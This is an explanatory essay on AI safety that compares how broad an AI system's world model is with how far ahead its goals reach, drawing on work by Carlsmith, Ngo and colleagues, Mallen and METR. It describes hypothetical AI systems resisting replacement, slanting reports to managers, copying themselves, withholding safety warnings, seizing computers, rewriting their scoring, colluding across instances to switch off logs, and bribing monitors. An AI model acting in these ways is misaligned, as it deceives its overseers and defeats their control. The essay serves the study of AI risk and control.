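# Breadth of an AI system's world model versus the time horizon of its goals

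## What the two dimensions are and how they differ

The breadth of an AI system's world model is how much of the physical and social world the system represents when it predicts the effects of its actions. The time horizon of its goals is how far in the future its intended outcomes are. A chess program represents only a board of 64 squares, while a large language model represents, with varying accuracy, banks, governments and the company that built it. A goal may end with the current email or extend for decades.

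Both properties matter to a long-running argument in AI safety that a capable system with the wrong goals would try to gain power over people, because power helps with almost any goal. People who make this argument tend to picture a system that understands the world at least as well as a head of state does and also cares about the far future. Either assumption could hold without the other, so a developer who could rule out only one would want to know whether that was enough to keep the system from seeking power.

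### World models, goals and rewards

A world model is whatever in a system predicts what will happen next, given the present situation and a possible action. A goal is the set of outcomes that the system chooses its actions to bring about. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, count a system as planning towards a goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

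Ngo and colleagues give the example of PlaNet, a program from 2018. PlaNet learns a representation of its current state, a transition model that predicts the next state from the present one and an action, and a reward model that estimates how good a state is. To choose an action, it generates many sequences of actions, runs each through the transition model, adds up the estimated reward along the predicted path, and shifts its proposals towards the sequences with the highest totals. The transition model is its world model, and the reward model is the closest thing it has to a goal. An engineer could improve either without changing the other. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the reward model has a systematic bias, a better transition model makes the system more competent at pursuing the wrong thing.

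Few AI systems divide neatly into a world model and goals. A large language model is a single network, and when Ngo and colleagues wrote, it was an open question how far such networks plan towards goals at all. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), an analysis from the foundation Open Philanthropy, therefore counts a system as a planner if its behaviour is close enough to planning that one can predict it on that basis, whatever its internal machinery. The same test works for the time horizon of a goal. A system has a ten-year goal if its choices shift with their foreseeable effects ten years out, regardless of how the network produces those choices.

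Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error method by which developers train many AI agents. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score for a single step is the reward. An episode is the stretch of actions that training scores together, such as one game of Go or one attempt to repair a piece of software. Designers often make later rewards count for less by means of a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. Training then pushes up the sum

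r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now and r₃ the reward three steps from now. With γ at 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half of one percent of an immediate one. With γ at 0.999 it keeps 95 percent of its value. A steady reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999, and people often quote that figure as the rough number of steps that matter. The discount factor is a property of the training score. The system that comes out of training may or may not have a goal with the same weighting.

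Carlsmith defines power as roughly the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment, such as money, computing capacity, access, and influence. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep power because it helps with some further goal. He distinguishes it from ordinary harm with the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers meant it to supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only town A during certain storms. The people of town B may suffer badly, but the system is not seeking power. It would be if it broke into other computers to get more capacity for planning town A's supply, or if it resisted engineers who tried to take away its control of the grid.

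### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties. Advanced capability means the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means the system has objectives and uses a model of the world to choose and carry out plans that serve them. Strategic awareness means the models it plans with are broad, informed and sophisticated enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

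Carlsmith suggests two questions as a rough test of strategic awareness: what would happen if the system had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off? A strategically aware system could answer about as well as people can. The Go program AlphaGo fails because its model covers only the board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars also fail because, as far as he understands, they combine a sparse route map with short-range predictions of traffic. A system must also use its knowledge to choose its actions, so a language model that can write a good essay on how coups succeed but never draws on that knowledge when it acts does not qualify.

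Strategic awareness is a condition on the world model and its use in planning, not on the goal. Agentic planning requires a goal, but the goal can have any time horizon. Carlsmith does not assume that a planner's objectives are "long-term", simple, or constant across circumstances. The planning need not be continuous either. A system can count even if it has no objectives until someone gives it a task, or if it plans only a single action. A system could therefore have all three properties even if its goals extend only a few hours ahead.

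Carlsmith's instrumental convergence hypothesis is that a system with the three properties will by default seek power in ways its designers did not intend if it plans in pursuit of faulty objectives. He states it without a time horizon. This leaves a gap in the argument, because his reason is that power would promote the system's objectives, and whether it would depends on when the objectives must be met and how long the power takes to become useful. He brings in time later, when he discusses how designers might control a system's objectives. He describes the most typically dangerous systems as ones that plan strategically for long-term objectives, and he considers myopic goals, meaning goals with a short time horizon, as a possible safeguard. A system with myopic goals may still know a great deal.

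Ngo and colleagues use a related concept, situational awareness, which they take from Ajeya Cotra. It is the ability to identify which knowledge is relevant to the system itself and its context, and to use that knowledge when choosing actions. This includes knowledge of how human supervisors will react to a given behaviour, what hardware the system runs on, and where other copies of it might be running. A March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 percent of a set of test questions about its architecture and training. Situational awareness covers only part of a world model and is a poor measure of the whole, since a system could have detailed knowledge of its own training and none of shipping, contract law or how a company board reaches a decision.

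### Broadly-scoped goals

Carlsmith leaves time out of his definitions, but Ngo and colleagues include it as one of several properties. Their argument relies on broadly-scoped goals, which they define as goals that extend to "long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks, or unprecedented situations". Because the list uses "or", a goal can qualify by having any one of these four properties.

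Long timeframes refer to a goal's time horizon, and large scales refer to its scope, or how much of the world it is about. A goal of keeping one painting intact for a thousand years has a long time horizon but a scope of about a square metre. Making as many people as possible laugh within the next minute is a goal with a wide scope and a very short time horizon. A goal covers a wide range of tasks if the system pursues it both when writing code and when answering letters. It applies to unprecedented situations if it still steers behaviour in circumstances unlike anything in training. For example, OpenAI's InstructGPT learned in fine-tuning to follow instructions in English and turned out to follow them in French as well, so its apparent goal extended to new situations while its time horizon stayed the same.

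Ngo and colleagues use an example from human life to show that the scale and time horizon of goals can expand separately. People grow up wanting the approval of those around them. Some come to want the approval of strangers across the world, and some want the approval of later generations.

There is a case for grouping these kinds of breadth together, because Ngo and colleagues expect them all to arise in much the same way, mostly when a system generalises beyond its fine-tuning. But a goal's scale affects how much power would be useful, while its time horizon affects how long that power stays useful and whether a slow, resource-intensive effort to get it could ever be worthwhile. The computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", so even a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to survive. Ngo and colleagues observe that this reason lasts only as long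 as it takes to fetch the coffee. If the goal were larger in scale, such as a coffee for everyone in the city this morning, the robot would have a use for a thousand vans, but only for the morning. If the goal were instead to bring one person a cup a day for twenty years, the robot would have a reason to stay in working order for all that time, and to care who owns the building and who has the authority to scrap it.

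The scope of a goal is also easy to confuse with the breadth of a system's model. A system may model the whole economy but have a goal that concerns only one warehouse shelf. It might still act far beyond the shelf, because it could keep the shelf full by influencing anything it models, such as the supplier's finances or the thinking of the manager who approves the orders. But a system can hardly aim at something its model does not represent, since it could not predict which actions would bring that thing about. The breadth of the model therefore limits the scope of the goal, but not the reverse. The time horizon depends on the model in a similar way, because a ten-year goal needs a model that can predict something about the tenth year, even if only a sales figure.

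### Four meanings of "horizon"

Writers on AI use "horizon" for several different lengths, only one of which is the time horizon of a goal. A coding agent might plan twenty steps ahead, train in two-hour episodes, and succeed half the time at tasks that take an engineer a day. The time horizon of its goal is separate from all three, and might extend only as far as a passing score on its current task.

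How many steps a planner looks ahead is a property of its search method. PlaNet considers action sequences of a fixed length, H steps, and a designer can set H as high as the available computing power allows. A short search can still serve a distant goal. Chess programs search some way ahead, then score each position they reach by estimating the chances of winning, perhaps forty moves later, instead of searching the rest of the game. A low H is therefore weak evidence that a system is myopic.

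The length of a training episode limits what training directly rewards, but it does not by itself determine what the trained system will aim at. Ten-minute episodes could produce a system that cares about next year, if such a goal happened to lead to good behaviour within the ten minutes. A system trained on month-long episodes could still care only about the next approving comment. How long a system runs also doesn't show how far ahead its goals extend. A program that will shut down in an hour can choose its actions for their effects a decade later, as a person does when signing a will.

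The task-length horizon, the one that appears most often in the news, measures ability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of mostly software and research tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a human takes. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success. For OpenAI's o3 it was about 110 minutes, and the figure for the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By then METR had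 few tasks long enough to test the leading models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running page of results, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

The time-horizon figure is easy to misread, even as a measure of ability. METR explains that it does not measure how long a model can work alone, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. The figure depends on the kind of work too. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the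 estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

A model's task-length horizon doesn't directly show what the model cares about. An electrician can spend a month competently rewiring a house without caring whether the wiring lasts the winter. The two are connected in one way: completing a long task requires choosing early steps for the sake of later ones, so a system with a long task-length horizon must be able to choose actions for their later effects. It can stop doing so when the task ends. Carlsmith suspects that training on tasks with many sequential steps will tend to produce longer-term goals anyway, but that is a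 prediction about training, not something METR measures.

### One purchasing system in four versions

Suppose a supermarket chain puts an AI system in charge of buying for 400 shops. Every evening the system places orders, sends messages to suppliers and writes a short report for head office. Its goal is the margin on what the shops sell, less the cost of what spoils. Head office plans to replace it in three months. Four versions of the system have the same permissions and planning skill. They differ only in how much of the world they model and in whether their goal covers just tomorrow's margin or the margin over the next ten years.

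An AI system that orders stock for a chain of shops might have a narrow world model, covering only stock, past sales, prices, delivery times, shelf life and the weather. If its goal extended only one day ahead, it could notice that a shop is low on milk and that tomorrow will be hot, but it would have reason to order only what will sell tomorrow. It would turn down an excellent price on rice that takes a month to sell, because its goal gives no value to rice still on the shelf tomorrow night. The system would be a bad buyer for the chain but would cause no other trouble.

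With a ten-year goal, the system could also learn slow patterns from the same data. For example, customers who find an empty shelf three times stop coming, and a supplier's prices creep up once the chain buys from nobody else. The system would have reason to hold reserves, spread its orders, and lose money this spring on a trial product to learn about demand. Some of this is gaining and keeping resources, on the scale of a stockroom. But it would do nothing about its coming replacement, which may affect its ten-year margin more than any price of rice, because its model does not include head office. The model also leaves out any effect its reports have on the people who read them.

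The broad model adds those people and much else, including which managers read the report and what impresses them, which supplier cannot meet its payroll this week, who maintains the servers, and what the contract for the system provides. With a one-day goal, this version could foresee its replacement but would have no reason to prevent it, because it aims only at tomorrow's margin. It could bluff the desperate supplier into a ruinous discount, withhold a food-safety warning until the shops close, or try to delay a shutdown due at noon. It would ignore the lawsuit and the loss of the supplier, because they come later. This version could be reckless, and with enough skill it could do serious damage in a day, but it has no use for influence that takes a year to build.

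The version with the broad model and the ten-year goal knows no more than the broad, one-day version, but it has reason to act on more of what it knows. The replacement threatens almost everything it aims at, so it has reason to slant its reports so that managers come to depend on it, to tie the chain into long contracts that only it can administer, to ask for control of pricing and later of shop leases, and perhaps to get a copy of itself running somewhere else. It also has reason to behave impeccably in the meantime, because suspicion now could cost it years of margin. Its goal is still only about groceries, but the means it has reason to use extend as far as its world model does.

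A system that has a reason to seek power may still not do so. Carlsmith presents instrumental convergence as an empirical claim and allows for systems that never consider power-seeking plans, or that have objectives on which such plans score very low. The system might also be bad at manipulating managers, which is why he lists advanced capability separately.

The four versions are extremes, and most real systems would fall somewhere between them. Breadth grows piecemeal. Someone adds the suppliers' accounts to the model, later the staff emails, later the licence under which the chain runs the system, and each addition reveals particular actions the system could take. Both Carlsmith and Ngo and colleagues treat the kinds of awareness they define as matters of degree. The time horizon also varies by degree, and the discount factor gives a rough scale for it. Suppose the purchasing system earns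 about the same margin every day and discounts by the day. With a factor of 0.9, less than 0.01 percent of the total value it assigns to those margins comes from after the planned replacement at three months. With a factor of 0.99, the share is about 40 percent, though a margin ten years away is still worth practically nothing to it. So a system with a broad model has reason to resist replacement only if its goal extends past the time when resistance would bring a benefit, which need not be a decade away.

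## Arguments about systems with broad models and short-term goals

The purchasing system with a broad model and a one-day goal could foresee its own replacement and had no reason to prevent it. If every system with short-term goals were like that, a developer could let a system learn almost anything about the world and keep it safe by giving it only short-term goals. There is a good argument that they are all like that, but it assumes that gaining useful power takes longer than the system's goal lasts and that systems with short-term goals act separately, and either assumption may be false.

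### Why a short time horizon protects

Carlsmith argued in 2021 that a long time horizon gives a system time to gain power and then use it. It also makes early sacrifices worthwhile, such as months of good behaviour aimed at getting developers to deploy the system. A myopic system has less reason to deceive people or collect resources when the benefit comes late. He adds that such a system is more likely to give up power once it no longer needs it. For example, the coffee-fetching robot would need its thousand vans only for the morning.

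In 2021, Carlsmith treated myopia as one of several possible safeguards. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he made an adequate time horizon a precondition of what he calls going rogue, which means seeking power in harmful ways that nobody intended. He groups the preconditions under agency, motivation and incentives.

The agency conditions are that the system can plan, that its plans drive its behaviour, and that it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out. Its search for plans must also find some that involve seizing power, which takes a fairly broad world model. The motivation conditions are that it cares about the consequences of its actions, and far enough ahead to have time to get the power and use it. The incentives condition is that seeking power looks better to the system than its other options, after it has accounted for the risks.

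A system with a broad model and a short-term goal can meet all the conditions on agency but not the condition on time horizon. Carlsmith's example is a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Breaking into other computers might help in principle, but ten minutes may not be long enough.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, had already applied this reasoning to AI takeover. He supposes that no AI system could take control from people, or even of its own scoring, in less than six months. Under that assumption, a system that cares only about its score on the current episode, and whose episodes last less than six months, has no reason to attempt a takeover or help with one. If it learned that other AI systems were planning a takeover, it would have a reason to tell people if doing so could raise its score. He contrasts this system with a schemer, his term for a system that performs well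 in training in order to gain power later. A schemer aims for takeover from the beginning and might plant flaws in its developer's software to use years later.

Short-term goals could therefore make AI systems useful for monitoring other AI systems. In *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Alex Mallen argues that a company might use one copy of a model to watch another. If the watching copy cares only about its own score, and its score rises when it catches misconduct, it gains nothing by covering for the other copy. But if the misconduct is too subtle for developers to confirm even after it is pointed out, the watching copy has no incentive to report it. Carlsmith similarly argues that looking for back doors in code or judging whether an action is suspicious doesn't seem to need a long-term goal.

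Short-term goals also make a badly motivated system easier to detect. Mallen describes an "honest test", in which developers give a system real control over its own training and score inside an isolated computer, tell it so, and see what it does. A system whose only goal is a high current score has reason to set the score to the maximum at once, even if the developers will then refuse to deploy it, whereas a system with a long-term goal has reason to decline and wait for a better opportunity. The test works only if the system believes the offer, and Mallen thinks it may well not, because it cannot rule out that the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away.

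### How short is short enough

The protection a short horizon gives depends on what the system can do within it. Carlsmith warned in 2021 that a time span short enough to be safe might stop being safe if systems could do more in it. In his 2025 essay, he likewise says the necessary horizon depends on how fast a system can gain and use power.

Suppose a system cares only about how much work it finishes by a fixed deadline. It can work steadily throughout, or it can first seize extra computers, which takes 3 hours, stops all other work, and doubles its speed afterwards. With a deadline 5 hours away, steady work gets 5 hours' worth done, while seizing the computers leaves 2 hours at double speed, or 4 hours' worth. With a deadline 8 hours away, steady work gets 8 hours' worth done and seizing the computers gets 10. Seizing the computers gets more done only if the deadline is more than 6 hours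 away. If the system gets better at breaking in and needs just 1 hour, that threshold falls to 2 hours.

In general, if seizing the computers takes s hours and multiplies the system's speed by k, it pays with a deadline T hours away when

k(T − s) > T, which means T > ks/(k − 1).

For a doubling of speed, the threshold is 2s. For a tenfold increase that takes 3 hours to seize, it is 3 hours and 20 minutes. The threshold never falls below s, because power that arrives after the deadline is no use to the system. To that extent, the argument that myopia protects is sound. But s depends on the system's skill and on other people's security, neither of which is a property of its goal. If a break-in doubles the system's speed, a developer who keeps every task under 4 hours is safe from the 3-hour break-in but exposed to the 1-hour one, even though the system's goal is the same in both cases.

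The example leaves out several factors that would change the 6-hour threshold. If the system can keep working at normal speed while a background process does the break-in, the seizure is worthwhile whenever the deadline is more than 3 hours away. If the break-in has a three-in-four chance of success and failure means that the system finishes nothing, the threshold rises from 6 hours to 9. If the chance of success is only one in two, the seizure isn't worthwhile however distant the deadline is.

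The gain also depends on how ambitious the system's goal is. A system with 8 hours to do a job has almost no reason to seize anything if the work takes 4 hours, but it has a strong reason if the work takes 10, because 5 hours at double speed is exactly enough to finish. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith compares the goal of making as many paperclips as possible across all time and space with the goal of making between three and five before 5 pm today. A system with the modest goal can much more easily achieve over 99 percent of it without a destructive bid for power. He doesn't think a modest goal guarantees restraint, since a system whose goal is to solve one mathematics problem correctly could still use enormous computing resources to check its answer repeatedly.

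Carlsmith remarks that most people will not devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Similarly, a system with short-term goals will only seek power it can gain quickly, so it matters how much power can be gained that way. Access to computers can take minutes or hours to gain. Gaining the trust of officials or the ownership of factories usually takes much longer, because it depends on the speed of people and physical processes. This supports Carlsmith's expectation in 2025 that the most harmful forms of power-seeking, those aimed at very large amounts of resources, will need a fair amount of patience. The support is weaker wherever institutions let software approve payments, change access rights or run equipment without human involvement.

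A system with a short horizon can also be hard to deter, like the one-day purchasing system that ignored the coming lawsuit. Mallen notes that a system seeking a score on the current episode may care little about getting caught afterwards, and that the current episode is its only chance to act. Developers have fewer ways to discourage such a system, though they are more likely to notice it early.

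Carlsmith points out that a system with short-term goals may not learn to measure time in hours. If training always gave it 100 clicks and keystrokes to finish a task, it may have learned a limit of 100 actions, which could take a minute or, if a user is slow to reply, a month. In his 2021 analysis, he mentions the stranger possibility that a system might find ways to stop and restart its internal clock. A sharp deadline is also a simplification, since a system that discounts later outcomes cares less about them the further away they are.

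### How long a score-seeking system takes its episode to be

Much of the recent argument about short-term goals concerns score-seeking, in which a system pursues a high score on the current task or episode for its own sake. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes this from instrumental reward-seeking, in which a model pleases its overseers now to accomplish something else later. Only a score-seeking system has a time horizon that ends with the episode. Mallen therefore asks how long such a system would think its episode is once people have given it the means to do serious damage.

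He points out that an episode, meaning the actions scored together, need not be a single conversation or piece of work. If developers train a system to check its own earlier work and score the check separately, the check is a separate episode. Many separate conversations are part of the same episode if their results determine one shared score.

A takeover takes many actions, and a score-seeking system would have to complete them before it is scored. In Mallen's example of a short episode, a system builds a single training environment and then gets its score, and it could hardly disempower humanity in that time. If the system treats its entire deployment as one long episode, a takeover becomes a much more plausible way to get a high score. It could spend the early weeks gaining access, the middle weeks extending it, and the last weeks making sure that nobody can give it a low score.

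To act this way, a system has to know how people decide its score, who could change it, and how it might gain control over them, and it has to care only about the score. Its time horizon then depends partly on its world model, because the goal "score well on this episode" has no fixed length until the system forms a belief about when the episode ends. Two copies with the same goal could have horizons of ten minutes and ten months if one expects a score after every reply and the other expects one score for the year's work. Breadth and time horizon are therefore not fully independent for a score-seeking system, and a developer could lengthen the horizon just by giving the system new information about how it will be assessed.

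This is harder to predict in deployment, where there may be no score, and Mallen thinks it is unclear what a score-seeking system would do then. It may act on the possibility that it is still in training, however unlikely that seems, and imagine the most probable way this could be true. A system trained only on hour-long episodes would presumably imagine another one. Developers may also keep training the system during deployment, in which case the length of its episodes depends on how they set up the scoring.

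Developers can misjudge how long an episode is. Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode, a natural unit such as a game of chess or a chat with one user, from the incentivized episode, the span over which training actively penalises a system for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can be no longer than six months, but it could easily be longer than one chat. He also warns against editing scores after an episode has ended. A system trained this way might come to want a certain number in a database never to be changed, which would give it a reason to hold on to power indefinitely. Carlsmith doesn't count this as true score-seeking, but the two are similar enough that training could produce one instead of the other.

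*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Mallen, Redwood Research, May 2026) considers why a system that wants only a high score would take over anything when people could easily give it that score. Mallen partly doubts that such an unambitious goal would directly motivate a system to take over the whole world. But he argues that a sufficiently capable system may find it more reliable to enforce the outcome than to leave it to people, who are unpredictable and may be in the middle of a struggle over who controls AI.

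The answer is persuasive only for a system that is nearly certain to succeed at a takeover. If people will grant full marks 99 times in 100, and a failed takeover means no marks, a takeover is the better choice only if it succeeds more than 99 times in 100. This supports Mallen's proposal that developers give score-seeking systems most of what they seek as long as the systems appear to cooperate. He doesn't expect this to work for systems of unlimited ability, and he thinks it might make systems less useful.

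Developers can also keep the episodes small. Mallen compares giving one system the whole task of advancing the frontier of AI capabilities with dividing it among many systems. Each might work on making one part of training more efficient, using a small share of the budget. This would probably get less done, for the same reasons that bureaucracies are inefficient. In a more extreme version, the system chooses each action only to increase the score credited to that action. Some training methods, such as MONA, push systems toward this behavior, and Mallen thinks it would be nearly impossible to take over the world with a single action. But a company that runs thousands of small tasks also has thousands of instances of the same system, and they might help one another.

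### Cooperation across episodes

An attack that takes too long for one episode might be possible if it is split across a hundred. One instance could copy a password into a shared file, another could use it to switch off a log, and a third could rewrite the program that assigns scores. Each instance would need to know that the others exist, what they are likely to do, and how its part fits into the attack. It would also need a reason to take part, and Carlsmith identifies two. Either the systems want the same thing, or they have different goals and make a deal that serves them all.

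Copies of a model don't automatically share a goal. Each copy's goal may be a high score for itself, and Carlsmith compares such selfish copies to clones of a psychopathic egoist. They would need a deal to cooperate, and short-term goals make deals difficult. Carlsmith illustrates this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each day's agent can take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If everyone gives for ten days, the agents of days two to ten collect 90 between them, and if everyone takes, the ten agents collect 10. But each agent gets 1 more by taking, whatever the previous day's agent did.

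Training doesn't always teach the selfish choice. Carlsmith reports experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which simple agents learned to take under one common training algorithm. Under another, agents trained with some settings learned to give about 90 percent of the time. A developer who defines each day as an episode therefore can't assume that the system will treat it as one.

Another difficulty for a plot to seize control of scoring is that whichever instance ends up in control of the scores has no selfish reason to reward the instances that helped, and they can foresee this. Mallen identifies this as a case of Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in decision theory. A stranded traveller promises to pay a driver for a lift on reaching town. Once there, the traveller has no selfish reason to pay, so a driver who foresees this won't give the lift. Mallen notes that, in theory, reinforcement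 learning favours agents that wouldn't pay the driver.

The plot also has a free-rider problem. If the winners reward everyone equally, each instance does best to let the others take the risks. Suppose a thousand instances could each add a tenth of a percentage point to the plot's chance of success, at a one percent risk of getting caught and losing the score they would otherwise earn. Helping is then worthwhile only if the prize is more than ten times that score, and many scoring systems have a maximum that rules this out. The winners could try to reward each instance according to its contribution, but they might misjudge the contributions.

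Mallen nevertheless finds little reassurance in these obstacles, because the winners could reward their helpers while giving up almost nothing. They would only need to care slightly about other instances, or tend to keep agreements that required little of them. This is a good reply to the hitchhiker problem but a weaker one to free-riding, which arises from the risk each helper takes rather than the winner's reluctance to reward them. The obstacles also matter less to instances that can communicate with each other and have little to lose. AI agents did act together on a large scale in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

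Cooperation between generations of models is less of a worry if their goals are short-term. Carlsmith imagines a GPT-6 that cannot escape human control but leaves a back door in some code for a future GPT-8, trusting it to return the favour after taking over. GPT-6 would have a reason to do this if it cared what happens in GPT-8's time, but not if its goal ended with its current task, even if it were certain that GPT-8 would return the favour.

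### A long-term goal spreading through shared memory

A large group of short-term systems could also become dangerous if one of them acquired a long-term goal and passed it on. In his May 2026 essay, Mallen suggests several ways the first system might acquire such a goal. It might happen by chance, or because someone gave the system an unusually ambitious task. The system might hide a mistake, then have to hide the cover-up too, until it had a lot to lose from being discovered. Or it might find clear evidence that nobody is scoring it any more, wonder what it should now be trying to achieve, and reach an unpredictable answer.

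The goal could then spread through anything that other instances read or learn from, such as memory files, message channels, shared code, or further training during deployment. The first instance has to know which of these reach the others and what would persuade them. It also has to care about the distant future, or it would have no reason to recruit them. The others only have to be open to persuasion, and need no special knowledge or existing long-term goal. Mallen thinks long-term goals would tend to prevail over short-term ones, because a system that wants only a high score now has little reason to make later instances want the same.

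A similar contest could take place between goals within one system. Suppose a system gives 99 percent of the weight to its current score and one percent to a long-term goal. The score will usually determine what it does. But if several options all give the maximum score, the long-term goal will determine which one it chooses. Mallen raises this possibility for systems whose short-term goal is to stay in use. It complicates his proposal to give such systems most of what they want, which he acknowledges could strengthen any ambitious goals they also have.

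Mallen cites the period when Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, often called itself "MechaHitler", which shows that an odd trait can spread across many of a model's conversations. The example is weak evidence about goals, because a system can adopt a name without planning or giving anything up, whereas working for another instance's ten-year project would take effort away from its current task.

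The best reason to doubt that long-term goals would spread easily is that a truly score-seeking instance that found a recruiting message in its memory could ignore it, or report it if reporting raised its score. To succeed, the message would have to change what the instance cares about, or reach one that already had some long-term goals. Even in the argument that such goals could spread, the danger begins only once there is a long-term goal. That argument therefore casts doubt on the assumption that a system that is myopic at the start of its deployment will stay that way, but not on the claim that myopia protects while it lasts.

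Mallen thinks this kind of spread is currently the most plausible way for an AI company to directly lose control of systems it runs internally, though he considers all the ways implausible for now. He recommends limiting how much instances can communicate through channels people can't read, using monitors that keep no memory, and auditing systems throughout deployment instead of only before it. In the usual test of a company's safeguards, a team of people plays a hostile AI and chooses all its actions. Mallen proposes a new test in which the team would control only a small, perhaps random, share of the actions and would try to cause a failure somewhere else.

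### Rewards from outsiders and future systems

A system that wants only a high score is easy to bribe, because its developer can provide one, but so can a hacker with access to the scoring program or another AI instance with larger ambitions. Mallen suggests that this could allow a group of selfish instances to cooperate. One ambitious instance would promise the others high scores in return for their help. They could believe the promise if that instance looked able to win, since it would give up little by keeping its word. They would need to know what it was offering and whether it could deliver, but they wouldn't have to care about its plans.

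A bribe promised for after a successful takeover, however, may come too late for a system with a short-term goal. This depends on exactly what the system wants. A reward next year is worthless to a system that wants a high number to appear before the episode ends. But if the system wants this episode to have a high score, no matter when the score is recorded, a reward next year is as good as one today, and its goal is less short-term than it seems. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen considers it possible that monitors will be too myopic to care about such late rewards. He also suggests that developers delete the records of what monitors did, so that nobody could later reward a particular decision.

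In a more speculative version, a system might help someone gain power without being offered anything. It would work out for itself that whoever holds power in the future, human or AI, could use a small share of their resources to reward past systems that helped them get it. This again requires the system to care about rewards that come much later. Carlsmith describes a variant without that requirement, in which a system comes to believe that it is probably in a simulation run by AI systems that have already taken over the world. These AI systems supposedly reward simulated systems immediately for supporting a takeover, in order to influence the real short-term systems of the past, which couldn't tell whether they were simulated. A system that reasoned this way would need an extraordinarily broad world model, but its goal could have a time horizon of only minutes.

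Carlsmith gives this argument little weight. It depends on disputed views about how a system should estimate its chance of being in a simulation and whether that estimate should influence its actions. It also requires the system to conclude that hostile AI systems are running the simulation, though the operators could as easily be people, who might reward loyalty instead. Unless the system has some reason to expect one kind of operator more than the other, the imagined rewards give it reasons for both loyalty and disloyalty. Ordinary bribery requires none of these assumptions, and developers have more practical reason to guard against it. Mallen proposes training several copies of a system in situations that look identical but have scoring rules written by different people, then deploying only the copy that learned from the developer's rules. The hope is that this copy will have learned to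 respond only to its developer's rewards.

Developers might also want to use the same susceptibility to get long-range work from systems with short-range goals. *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal Mallen published in April 2026, describes how to get long-term forecasts from myopic systems by linking short forecasts in a chain. Instead of waiting ten years to score a prediction, a developer could score it next week against the forecast a system makes then, score that forecast against the following week's, and so on until the outcome is known. Each system would need to care only about the coming week, even though its forecast concerned an event ten years away. Developers could then reward other work according to its predicted long-term effects, so that short-term systems would work towards a long-term result. Mallen warns that this might make the systems more responsive to distant incentives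 that the developer doesn't control, and that the consequences could be worse if a system found a way to game the long-term measure.

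## Arguments about systems with narrow models and long-term goals

A system with a long-term goal and a narrow world model can have strong reasons to gain power but be unable to recognize them. The supermarket's narrow buyer with a ten-year goal did nothing about its coming replacement because its model did not include head office. A developer might therefore hope to keep systems safe by keeping their models small, however far ahead they plan. Game-playing programs already combine long-term planning with narrow models, and they have never tried to stop anyone from switching them off. But this safeguard can fail if the model widens, if the system picks up ways of gaining power that it does not understand, or if people give it power it never sought.

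### Planning to the end of a game

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned three board games and 57 Atari video games without being given their rules. In the board games, its only reward comes at the end (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). The discount factor is 1, so a win on move 200 counts as much as a win on move 20. In Atari, the factor is 0.997 per decision and MuZero makes a decision every four frames, giving an effective horizon of about 333 decisions, or 22 seconds of play.

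Like PlaNet, MuZero tries out sequences of moves in a learned model. It represents each position as a set of numbers, called a hidden state, and uses it to estimate the immediate reward, the moves worth trying next, and the eventual result. Training requires the hidden state only to support these three estimates, not to describe the board, so the model covers only what helps to predict scores in the games MuZero has played. The model includes no events after the end of a game, and if the search runs past that point, the network should keep predicting the same value for every further move.

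Longer searches made MuZero much stronger at Go, so more computing power would help it win. But its only actions in Go are to place a stone on one of 361 points or to pass, and in its model no sequence of those actions leads to a faster computer. A longer time horizon would not change this. If MuZero played one move a day, a 200-move game would last more than six months, but it would still do nothing to stop a technician who planned to unplug it before the game ended.

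Carlsmith counts MuZero as a planner, and within a game it does something like seeking power. He suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. By that measure, a chess program gains and keeps power all the time, as when it refuses to give up its queen for a pawn. It also makes sacrifices for a stronger position thirty moves later, but the power it gains is of no use outside the game.

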